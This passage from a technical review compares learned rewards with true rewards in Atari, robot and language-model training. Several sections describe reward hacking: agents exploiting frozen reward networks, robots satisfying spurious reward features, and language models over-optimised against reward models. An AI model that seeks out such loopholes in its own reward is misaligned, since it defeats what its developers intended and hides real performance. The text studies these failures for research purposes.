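ILDE (Imitation Learning with Double Exploration), the main method of Zhao and colleagues, combines three rewards: one from the classifier in VAIL, GIRIL's prediction error, and a bonus for images that differ from others the agent has recently seen.

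The expert was again a PPO agent, and ILDE learned from the same fragments of a single life as VAIL and IQ-Learn did. The fragments range from about 12 decisions in Star Gunner to 200 in Demon Attack, or 1 to 13 seconds of play. ILDE then trained for 50 million steps and beat the expert in all six games, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score.

That average falls to 4.1 without Q\*bert, where the ratio is 11.3. In Star Gunner, ILDE beat the expert by about 2,900 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 38,557 across ten runs. The expert was also weak in some games. In Beam Rider, ILDE scored 11,453 points, about six times the expert's score but still below the human reference. It scored well above that reference in Q\*bert and Krull.

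### How much of the gain comes from the demonstrations?

In GIRIL and ILDE, probably only a small part does. Zhao and colleagues removed ILDE's rewards one at a time and averaged the results over the six games.

| Rewards used | Average relative to expert | Games in which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 |
| Without the classifier's reward | 4.71 | 5 |
| Prediction error only (GIRIL) | 4.87 | 5 |
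| Without the bonus for new images | 3.50 | 4 |
| Without the prediction error | 0.64 | 2 |
| Classifier's reward only (VAIL) | 0.37 | 1 |

Removing the classifier, the only part that rewards the agent for resembling the expert, lowers the average by 12%. The Beam Rider score does not change, and the Krull score rises. Removing the prediction error lowers the average by 88%.

The ablations do not test whether the demonstration is essential, since none of them removes it altogether. The large drop could mean that it is, because the prediction network learned from the demonstration. But the network mainly rewards the agent for going beyond what the demonstration shows, and a network trained on a few seconds of random play might do the same.

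Another of their experiments comes close. They replaced up to half of the expert's actions in Beam Rider with random ones and trained ILDE on the resulting recordings. With half the actions random, it scored 10,735, compared with 11,453 for clean recordings, which is well within the variation between runs. They present this as robustness to noise, but we would also expect this result if the quality of the demonstration hardly mattered.

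More recordings did not help GIRIL either. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of full games from one to ten, its score stayed at about 415 in Breakout and fell from 1,074 to 910 in Space Invaders. One game may already contain everything the network needs, but we would normally expect a method that inferred the player's intentions to improve with ten times the evidence.

Curiosity can also work without any demonstration. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained PPO agents on 48 Atari games, using as the only reward the error of a network that predicted what would happen next. This network kept learning during play, so familiar situations became less rewarding. The researchers hid the ends of games from the agents, which rules out the simplest form of survival bias. The better of their two main versions outscored random play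 in 75% of the games, and in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the true reward.

In Breakout, the pattern of the wall becomes less familiar and harder to predict as the ball breaks more bricks. Losing the last ball brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for reaching what it can't yet predict therefore learns to keep the ball in play and break bricks, even though it gets no reward for points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers reward players for reaching new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score.

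Random play is a low standard to beat, and curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Curiosity can also lead agents to do something other than win. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the rally going for so long that the emulator broke down. These experiments show that agents can score well in some games without a demonstration, but they don't measure how much a demonstration adds to GIRIL or ILDE.

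Agents trained with the constant reward of 1 per step scored 5,584 in Beam Rider and 17,074 in Q\*bert, higher than the PPO experts in both the GIRIL and ILDE studies. The training conditions differed, and the constant-reward scores come from the best of three runs. Even so, an agent can beat the expert in those two games without any knowledge of what the expert was trying to do.

The ranked recordings contribute more to T-REX and D-REX, at least in Enduro and Seaquest, where survival alone earns almost no points. T-REX's Enduro score fell when people ranked the games inaccurately, which also suggests this.

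Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE's success depends partly on whether seeking novelty also scores points. Its advantage was smaller on simulated robots, where new situations are less closely tied to the goal. On the walking task Walker2d, ILDE averaged 998 points and GIRIL 997.

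## Why do agents score less on a learned reward than on the true one?

Comparisons between learned and true rewards usually also change something else, such as the learning algorithm or the length of training. Ibarz and colleagues came closest to changing only the reward. They compared agents trained on a learned reward with agents trained on the game's score, using the same algorithm, DQfD, and the same recordings of human play for both. The learned reward led to lower scores in seven of nine games and higher scores in Pong and Private Eye.

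### One algorithm, two rewards

The learned rewards in the table come from 6,800 synthetic comparisons and 1,000 automatic labels. The fourth column shows the score on the learned reward divided by the score on the true reward. The last column shows the score on the true reward divided by the human demonstrator's average. In both columns, random play is 0%.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned relative to true | True relative to demonstrator |
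|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 78% | 30% |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 849% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 301% |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 32% | 150% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 14% |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | 125% | 250% |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 59% |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 24% |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 3.5% | 17% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the agent's score relative to the demonstrator's. In Q\*bert, 64% of 24% is about 16%. A perfect learned reward would have multiplied the agent's score by about 1.6, and the score would still have had to quadruple to match the demonstrator's. Most of the shortfall in Q\*bert therefore comes from optimisation, because DQfD plays far worse than the demonstrator even when trained on the true reward. The same is true of Beam Rider and Montezuma's Revenge, and in Private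 Eye the learned reward causes none of the shortfall.

Seaquest is the opposite case. The learned reward lowers the score by a factor of about 29, and weak optimisation lowers it by a factor of six. Hero is the only game in which the agent beats the demonstrator with one reward but not the other. It reaches 150% of the demonstrator's level on the true reward and 49% on the learned one.

An agent that plays below expert level may still have learned the objective. In five of these nine games, an agent given the exact objective also fell short of the expert.

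Ibarz and colleagues warn that the table's comparison is unequal, because DQfD with the true reward received a reward at every step, while their own agents had feedback on less than 1% of their play. They argue that a fair comparison would show DQfD the reward in only 1% of its steps. They expect it would then play very poorly, but give no scores. The true-reward figures also appear to come from Hester and colleagues' earlier experiments, so the rules may have differed, for example on whether the agent could tell that a game had ended. The lead in Pong means little, since other agents trained on the true reward score 20 or 21 there.

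### Four possible causes

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes. The reward network may fit the comparisons badly, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. With human judges, some labels may be wrong, and the judges may want something other than points. The scores in the table come from the synthetic oracle, so wrong labels and different aims can't explain the gap.

The researchers checked the fit of the reward network in two ways. They first compared its loss with the lowest loss any network could reach. This minimum is above zero because a tie has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 even if the network predicts it perfectly. If 80% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 0.55.

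The loss came fairly close to its minimum in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50% to 100% above the minimum in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro, yet the agent played Enduro well. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips often differ by a single point, and the oracle still ranks one above the other. The network learned the events that matter, such as crashes, but not these tiny differences.

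The second check compared predicted and true reward over stretches of a trained agent's play. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 decisions. The researchers therefore ruled out a bad fit as the cause.

Even a network that fits its labels can be wrong about how much events are worth. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 points get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. The network can learn that the 100-point clip is worth much more than the 11-point clip only if other comparisons happen to link the two through clips with values in between. This is one reason the Seaquest agent undervalued rescuing divers.

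### When a good fit is not enough

In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not clearly raise the score in any game, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. This counts against the idea that a changing reward is the main handicap, at least for an algorithm that recalculates old rewards, as DQfD does here.

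In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse when trained on the frozen reward. The network's predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that earned a high learned reward but few points. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward from behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

This failure arose because the comparisons covered only the kinds of situation met by the earlier agent, which had trained alongside the network. In other situations the network's output is little more than a guess, and training pushes the new agent towards situations where the guess is highest. The two checks of fit could not reveal this, because they also used the earlier agent's play. None of the four causes quite describes the failure: the network had fitted its comparisons, the labels were correct, the oracle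 judged only by points, and the new agent was very good at raising the learned reward.

Small errors in the timing of a learned reward can be enough to create a loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the true reward less closely over 25 decisions than over 1,000, and they link this to the loopholes. Suppose a network gives some reward for approaching a key as well as for taking it. The total over a normal game is about right, but an agent that keeps stepping towards the key and back again can collect the reward for approaching it indefinitely.

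Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips probably showed many missed balls and few winning shots, because an untrained agent loses nearly every point. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

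*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied frozen rewards more closely, though in simpler environments, including HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training made the first agent better but made new agents trained on the frozen reward worse. With the longest training, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward network was trained on few examples of how a bad runner becomes a good one. The researchers suggest that it therefore gave poor guidance to beginners.

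Their other environment was a small two-room map where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely went outside, so the comparisons hardly covered the outer room, and single networks sometimes gave a high reward there by mistake. Many new agents headed for those places and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, because the networks' mistakes partly cancelled out. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks in their Atari experiments, but Ibarz and colleagues used only one, which may have made their frozen rewards easier to exploit, though no known Atari experiment has tested this.

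New agents can perform well on some frozen rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and the agents behaved nearly optimally in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Researchers have seen the same effect with long training on reward models for language.

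McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward can't train a new agent, the method has not really learned a reward function, but has used a temporary reward to teach one agent a policy. That may be all a user needs in a fixed environment, but the reward would be no use for training a better agent later.

### Why fresh labels helped

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the learned reward was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, they tended to correct the hacking. An agent that discovered a loophole began to use it often, so the loophole appeared in the clips being compared. The oracle ranked those clips below clips with real points, the network lowered its reward for the behaviour, and the agent stopped using the loophole.

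It takes few labels to notice a loophole that the agent uses often. Under the full schedule, the program requested about 50 comparisons per 100,000 decisions at the start of training and about five at the end. Five comparisons contain ten clips, so if a loophole fills half of the agent's play, the chance that ten randomly chosen clips all miss it is 1 in 1,024. A rare but disastrous behaviour could go unnoticed for much longer.

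The correction takes time. The researchers also saw scores drop for a while during ordinary training as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong. In a game, the agent only loses points, but the method would be less safe for a machine that can do damage before anyone compares the clips.

### What the reward depends on

A reward network can also predict rewards accurately from features that don't cause them. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward at each step of an expert agent's play. They blurred one patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In Breakout, where the agent scores when the ball hits a brick, the position of the ball mattered most. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most. The displayed score changes at the same step as the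 reward in Seaquest but one step later in Breakout, so only in Seaquest could the network detect points from the change in digits.

The researchers found a stranger rule in a simple grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the goal disappears from the image. The network had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. It gave almost 1 when the researchers removed the goal from an image, and almost 0 when the agent had reached one of two goals, leaving the other visible.

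Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a map with two goals. The faulty rule would fail only if the agent could make goals disappear in another way. A learned reward can be wrong in many situations without lowering the score, so its faults are hard to judge from the network alone.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give examples in which the fault is disastrous. They trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons each, nearly eight times as many as in the full Atari schedule. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of new comparisons that the learned reward predicted correctly.

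| Task | Accuracy | Success with true reward | Success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. A smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore correlated with better feeding, and the network rewarded the smallest signed value instead of the shortest distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate weakly with success in the recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

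Tien and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward or the optimisation caused the failure. They calculated the learned reward for the failed policy and for a policy trained on the true reward. If optimisation had been the problem, the policy trained on the true reward would have had the higher learned reward. But the failed policy scored higher in all three tasks (45 to 3 in the reaching task), so the learned reward was at fault.

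Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to behaviour because the test clips came from the same kind of play as the training clips. One reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse results than another with 98.5%. These reward networks did well on clips they had never seen, unlike the classifier in adversarial imitation that memorises its few recordings.

Withholding information from the reward network reduced performance even more. In the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network could no longer observe the food, and the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The reward network may therefore need more information than the policy does. Atari reward networks receive only the last four images, so they could assign the wrong reward to an event whose value depends on something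 that happened earlier.

Agents can be confused in this way even when they train on the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* describes the platform game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

That 2024 paper uses the term "reward confusion" for the same mistake in a learned reward. Once the coin moves, the agent stops getting the true reward but still gets the confused one.

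### Labels from people

Two of the causes arise when people, rather than an oracle, judge the clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for a death, and Ibarz and colleagues report that the agent became passive. The instructions may have contributed, since Christiano and colleagues had told their judges that a clip showing the agent's death was "definitely bad", and Ibarz and colleagues gave their annotators similar instructions.

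In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. After the agent loses a ball, play restarts with one that is easy to hit, so the agent sometimes gained learned reward by missing the ball on purpose.

These people wanted something slightly different from the score, but that can't fully explain the lower scores, because the agents didn't give them what they wanted either. Someone who dislikes deaths in Montezuma's Revenge presumably still wants the character to explore. The agent often received the penalty for dying and rarely received the reward for progress, so doing nothing became the safest choice.

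Coarse judgements did less damage. In Q\*bert, the human labels did not capture whether the agent changed the colour of one cube or two within a clip, but the reward learned from them still followed the score well over 1,000 decisions.

Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's answers, errors at this rate made little difference in most games but clearly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because rewards there are rare. If points appear in only 5% of 6,800 comparisons, 340 labels carry information about scoring, while a 10% error rate produces 680 wrong labels.

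### Is it a shortage of information?

The 6,800 comparisons in the full schedule cover at most about 0.7% of the agent's play. Each recorded answer is one of three (first clip, second clip or tie), so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Together, the answers carry at most about 10,800 bits, as much as 1,350 characters of plain text. The real figure is lower because many answers are predictable.

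The score provides far more information than the comparisons. If an agent scores in 1% of its decisions and all points count the same, the reward provides about 0.08 bits per decision on average. Over 50 million decisions, this comes to about 4 million bits, nearly 400 times the maximum for the comparisons.

This large difference doesn't prove that the labels were too few, because most of the 4 million bits only repeat a short rule such as "one point for each broken brick". If the number of labels were the main limit, adding more should reliably raise the score, but the results were mixed. Without demonstrations, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the DQN agent's score from 40 to 100 in Breakout but lowered it from 4,000 to 3,000 in Beam Rider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q\*bert. With A2C, increasing the labels from 3,300 to 5,500 raised the Q\*bert score from 5,000 to 13,000 and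 left the scores in four of the other five games unchanged. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each setting had only about three runs.

More informative answers did not reliably help either. When Christiano and colleagues had an oracle give the total reward in each clip instead of choosing between two clips, the results varied a good deal from game to game, but neither kind of answer was consistently better. Rewards in these tests were clipped, so the totals added less information than the full scores would have.

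Ibarz and colleagues also tried three ways to learn more from each label. Starting the reward network from one already trained on photographs gave slight gains in a few games. Sharing layers between the reward network and the policy, and using unlabelled images as extra training data, mostly made training less stable.

Michaud and colleagues came closest to removing the shortage, because they trained their networks on the exact reward at every recorded step. They then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or a network's predictions.

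| Game | True reward | Predicted reward | Predicted relative to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Even with exact labels, agents scored much less on the learned reward than on the true one. Hiding the score is a harsher test, because the networks had always seen it during their own training, but the gap is just as clear with the score visible. All the labels came from an expert's play, while a new agent starts by playing badly. This fits McKinney and colleagues' finding that rewards learned mostly from good play work poorly for training new agents. Together with the robot tasks, in which 52,326 comparisons were not enough, it suggests that which situations are labeled matters more than how many, at least beyond the first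 few thousand labels.

### Delaying or corrupting the true reward

Degrading the true reward can also show what makes it useful. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) withheld the score until the end of each game. The best policy stays the same, but the agent no longer sees which moments earned the points. A2C, PPO, Agent57 and a relative of R2D2 all scored about 2 in Breakout and −23 in Tennis, where the worst possible result is −24. Training was short, so longer runs might have done better.

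The researchers then added an approximate reward based on the games' instruction manuals. A language model read the manual and answered whether the player should touch each type of object, and the agent received +5 or −5 for touching one, depending on the answer. The program read object positions from the console's memory. With this addition, Agent57 scored 38 in Breakout and 0 in Tennis, and PPO scored 9 and −6. A rough reward given at the right moment can therefore be more useful than an exact one given late. Rewards learned from 1.7-second clips share this advantage, which may help explain how so few labels can train an agent.

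A program can also learn to divide a late reward among the earlier steps. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) trains a network to predict a reward for each step so that the predictions add up to the final score. To save computation, it samples 32 steps from a game of T steps and multiplies the sum of their predicted rewards by T/32. DQN then trains on the predictions. In three of four Atari games, this method beat other ways of dividing the reward, but in Road Runner it lost to a simpler method that gives every step the same credit.

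Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, kept the timing of the rewards but randomly replaced some with wrong ones. The table gives average PPO scores for three error rates. For the last column, they corrected the rewards using the known error rate.

| Game | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 70% wrong | 70% wrong, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 538 | 495 | 1,806 |
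| Carnival | 1,239 | 920 | 380 | 4,089 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 1,109 | 492 | 1,448 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 2,600 | 127 | 4,970 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 409 | 0 | 493 |

If the reward is either 0 or 1 and a share e of the rewards is flipped, a step that earned nothing has an average reward of e, and a step that earned a point has an average reward of 1 − e. The difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, a point is worth only 0.4 more than nothing. With e = 0.7, the difference is −0.4, so the agent learns to avoid scoring.

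The correction replaces each observed reward r with

(r − e)/(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 1.75 and an observed 0 becomes −0.75. A real point then averages 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 and a step without points averages 0, so both averages equal the true rewards. The corrected rewards vary more than the observed ones, so the agent needs more experience. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the experience needed that grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², which makes it about six times as large for e = 0.3 as for e = 0.

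The corrected agents in Alien and Carnival did about as well with 70% errors as with 10%, which shows that an agent can tolerate a lot of random error if the errors follow a known pattern and it receives enough rewards. But a frozen reward network makes the same mistake every time the agent returns to the same situation, so the mistake doesn't average out with more experience. An agent that finds an overvalued situation therefore has a reason to keep going back.

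## Does the gap appear outside Atari?

Learned rewards often fall short of known ones outside Atari too, but the size of the gap varies widely. It nearly disappears in many simulated-robot tasks, and in some robot tasks a learned reward works better than the task's own reward. On an arithmetic puzzle, language models trained on a learned reward do almost as well as those trained with an automatic checker, but they fall well behind on harder mathematics.

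### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested their comparison method on eight simulated-robot tasks as well as on Atari. With 700 comparisons per task, about an eighth of the number they used for Atari, agents' average scores nearly matched those from training on the true reward in all eight tasks, but training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic oracle, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which made it more useful for training.

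Human answers ranged from half as useful as an oracle's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human answers were more useful than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". Part of that success came from this hint, which the researchers wrote. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

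IQ-Learn, which infers a reward through its action values, also did well. Garg and colleagues gave it one demonstration per task, compared with 20 per game in Atari.

| Task | Trained expert | IQ-Learn | GAIL | IQ-Learn relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,533 | 3,546 | 3,253 | 100% |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 | 5,077 | 3,080 | 100% |
| Walker | 5,275 | 5,134 | 4,014 | 97% |
| Ant | 4,700 | 4,363 | 2,299 | 93% |
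| Humanoid | 5,313 | 5,227 | 233 | 98% |

These tasks have far smaller inputs and smoother rewards than Atari, the two differences that Tucker and colleagues had pointed out. In the tasks Christiano and colleagues used, the rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds.

The comparison with simulated robots can't establish that images and abrupt rewards cause the gap in Atari. The researchers also used different reinforcement learning algorithms for the robots, and the robots' actions are continuous movements instead of button presses. GAIL reached only 4% of the expert's score in Humanoid, so short inputs and a smooth reward are not enough for success. IQ-Learn's Atari results show that a method can succeed with images. Simulated robots can also fail badly on a learned reward, as they did in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

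### Improving a large robot policy

Recent robotics work starts from a policy that can already do part of the task. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, began with pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. They trained it further on demonstrations and then froze it. A much smaller network learned to copy the same demonstrations, and the robot carried out the average of the two networks' actions. Reinforcement learning then improved the small network, using the reward

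r(s, a) = α[log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)],

where π is the small network's policy before reinforcement learning, p is a policy that favours no action over any other, and α sets the scale. If π makes an action eight times as likely as p does, the reward is α log 8 ≈ 2.1α. If π makes it an eighth as likely, the reward is −2.1α. The researchers designed the network so that π falls back to p in situations unlike the demonstrations, which makes the reward there zero. This avoids a weakness of the frozen Atari rewards, whose values in unfamiliar situations were little more than guesses.

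The table shows the average success rate over 500,000 steps of training, calculated from the paper's figures. XQC and ResFit are reinforcement learning methods that use the task's own reward, which in five of the six tasks is −1 per step until the robot succeeds.

| Task | pi-0.5 alone | Own reward, XQC | Own reward, ResFit | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 64% | 87% | 94% |
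| Coffee | 78% | 38% | 97% | 95% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 18% | 85% | 79% |
| Threading | 14% | 3% | 2% | 79% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 29% | 99% | 99% |

XQC is the closest comparison because it had the same small network, the same demonstrations and the same kind of learning algorithm. Only the reward and a penalty for straying from the copied policy differed. The learned reward did better than XQC in every task, though the penalty may explain some of the difference. ResFit did slightly better than the learned reward in Coffee and clearly better in Mug Cleanup, so a success signal alone can be enough for a good algorithm. In Threading, which requires a precise insertion, the learned reward eventually raised the success rate from 14% to 92%. It brought no real progress in Nut Assembly, a long task.

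A known reward therefore does not always lead to better performance than a learned one. Here the known reward gives almost no information until the robot succeeds, as in Montezuma's Revenge, while the learned reward gives guidance at every step. However, the robot did not have to infer the whole goal, because the simulator ended each attempt when the robot succeeded. This leaked information about the goal, as a visible end of episode does in Atari.

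The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to push a cube along a track. After 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded almost every time. Training pi-0.5 instead on 50,000 more steps of human demonstrations gave a success rate of about 50%.

Scherer and colleagues also test more directly whether images are the obstacle. They trained robots on the same task, Square, with either exact object positions or camera images as input. The original version of their method did much worse with images. With the reward formula unchanged, a larger image network and a more stable critic greatly improved learning from images. Images make the problem harder, but much of the difficulty came from the learning algorithm and network design.

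### Checkers and reward models for language models

A language model is also a policy, with the user's prompt as the situation and the model's answer as the action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the clip-comparison method to text. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from those judgements to score answers.

For mathematics and programming, a program can often calculate the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the simplest case, a reward of 1 if the answer y equals the correct answer y\* and 0 otherwise. For code, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives compilers as an example of a checker. Researchers call training on such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The checker resembles an Atari score because it takes little compute, follows fixed rules and can score every answer the model produces.

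### Measuring over-optimisation

Training a language model too hard against a reward model can make its answers worse even as their scores rise. Researchers had often seen this but had not measured it carefully, because human judgements cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

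They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

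reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. At d = 4 the whole gain has disappeared. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The best-of-n formula was more than a description after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

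The fall resembles the reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen rewards. Gao and colleagues also attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model keeps favouring length even after it stops helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy acted only like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although this may depend on the training settings. The formula implies that collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds should add βd log k to the final score. The researchers did not test this prediction, but it fits the Atari experiments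 in which fresh labels corrected reward hacking.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

### How much do more comparisons help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the gain over the original policy is at most

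σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence (Gao and colleagues' d²), σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The program can't do better than choose the best of these, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve improves only about as fast as √(2 log m). Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this limit by just 41%. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), because moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit.

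Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, a curve based on √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

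Such slow growth is consistent with the Atari results, where doubling the number of labels did not reliably raise scores. But the pairs in this model are fixed before learning begins, while Atari agents kept producing new situations for people to judge. A new comparison may therefore help more in Atari than the formula suggests.

### The same language model trained both ways

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) is the closest parallel to the Atari comparison. It compares training the same language models with a checker and with a reward learned from expert answers. The learned reward is a form of adversarial imitation. A critic is given an expert's answer and the model's answer, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model receives a reward when the critic picks wrongly and a smaller reward for a tie. A single language model both writes the answers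 and acts as the critic.

Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver combines four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a large collection of general mathematics problems. The last column gives the improvement from the learned reward as a share of the improvement from the checker.

| Task and model size | Before training | Learned reward | Checker | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
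| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

In Countdown, checking a solution takes simple arithmetic, while finding one takes a search. In DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem. The results therefore fit the idea that a learned reward works best when judging a solution is much easier than finding one, although two tasks are too few to establish it.

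Two results match problems that Tucker and colleagues met in Atari. The critic trained partly on a store of the model's earlier answers. Removing this store lowered the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop in any of the tests. In Atari in 2018, training the classifier on more of the agent's past play had also helped. Showing the critic one answer at a time lowered accuracy to 36.9%. As the model's answers become more like the expert's, a critic that sees only one answer has to guess more often, so its reward becomes less informative.

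The method also works on tasks that have no checker, such as poetry. The largest model's poems beat the expert's in 25% of comparisons, versus 5.9% for a model trained only to copy expert poems. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, so this result depends on how it judges poetry.

### Checkable rewards can fail too

Rule-based checkers can reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested widely used checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format differed. For example, a checker may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solved harder problems with more complicated answers.

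Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with different rewards. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 41.0 before training and 55.0 after training with a purely rule-based reward. With a partly learned reward, in which a small language model re-examined the answers that the rules had rejected, the score after training was higher, at 57.3.

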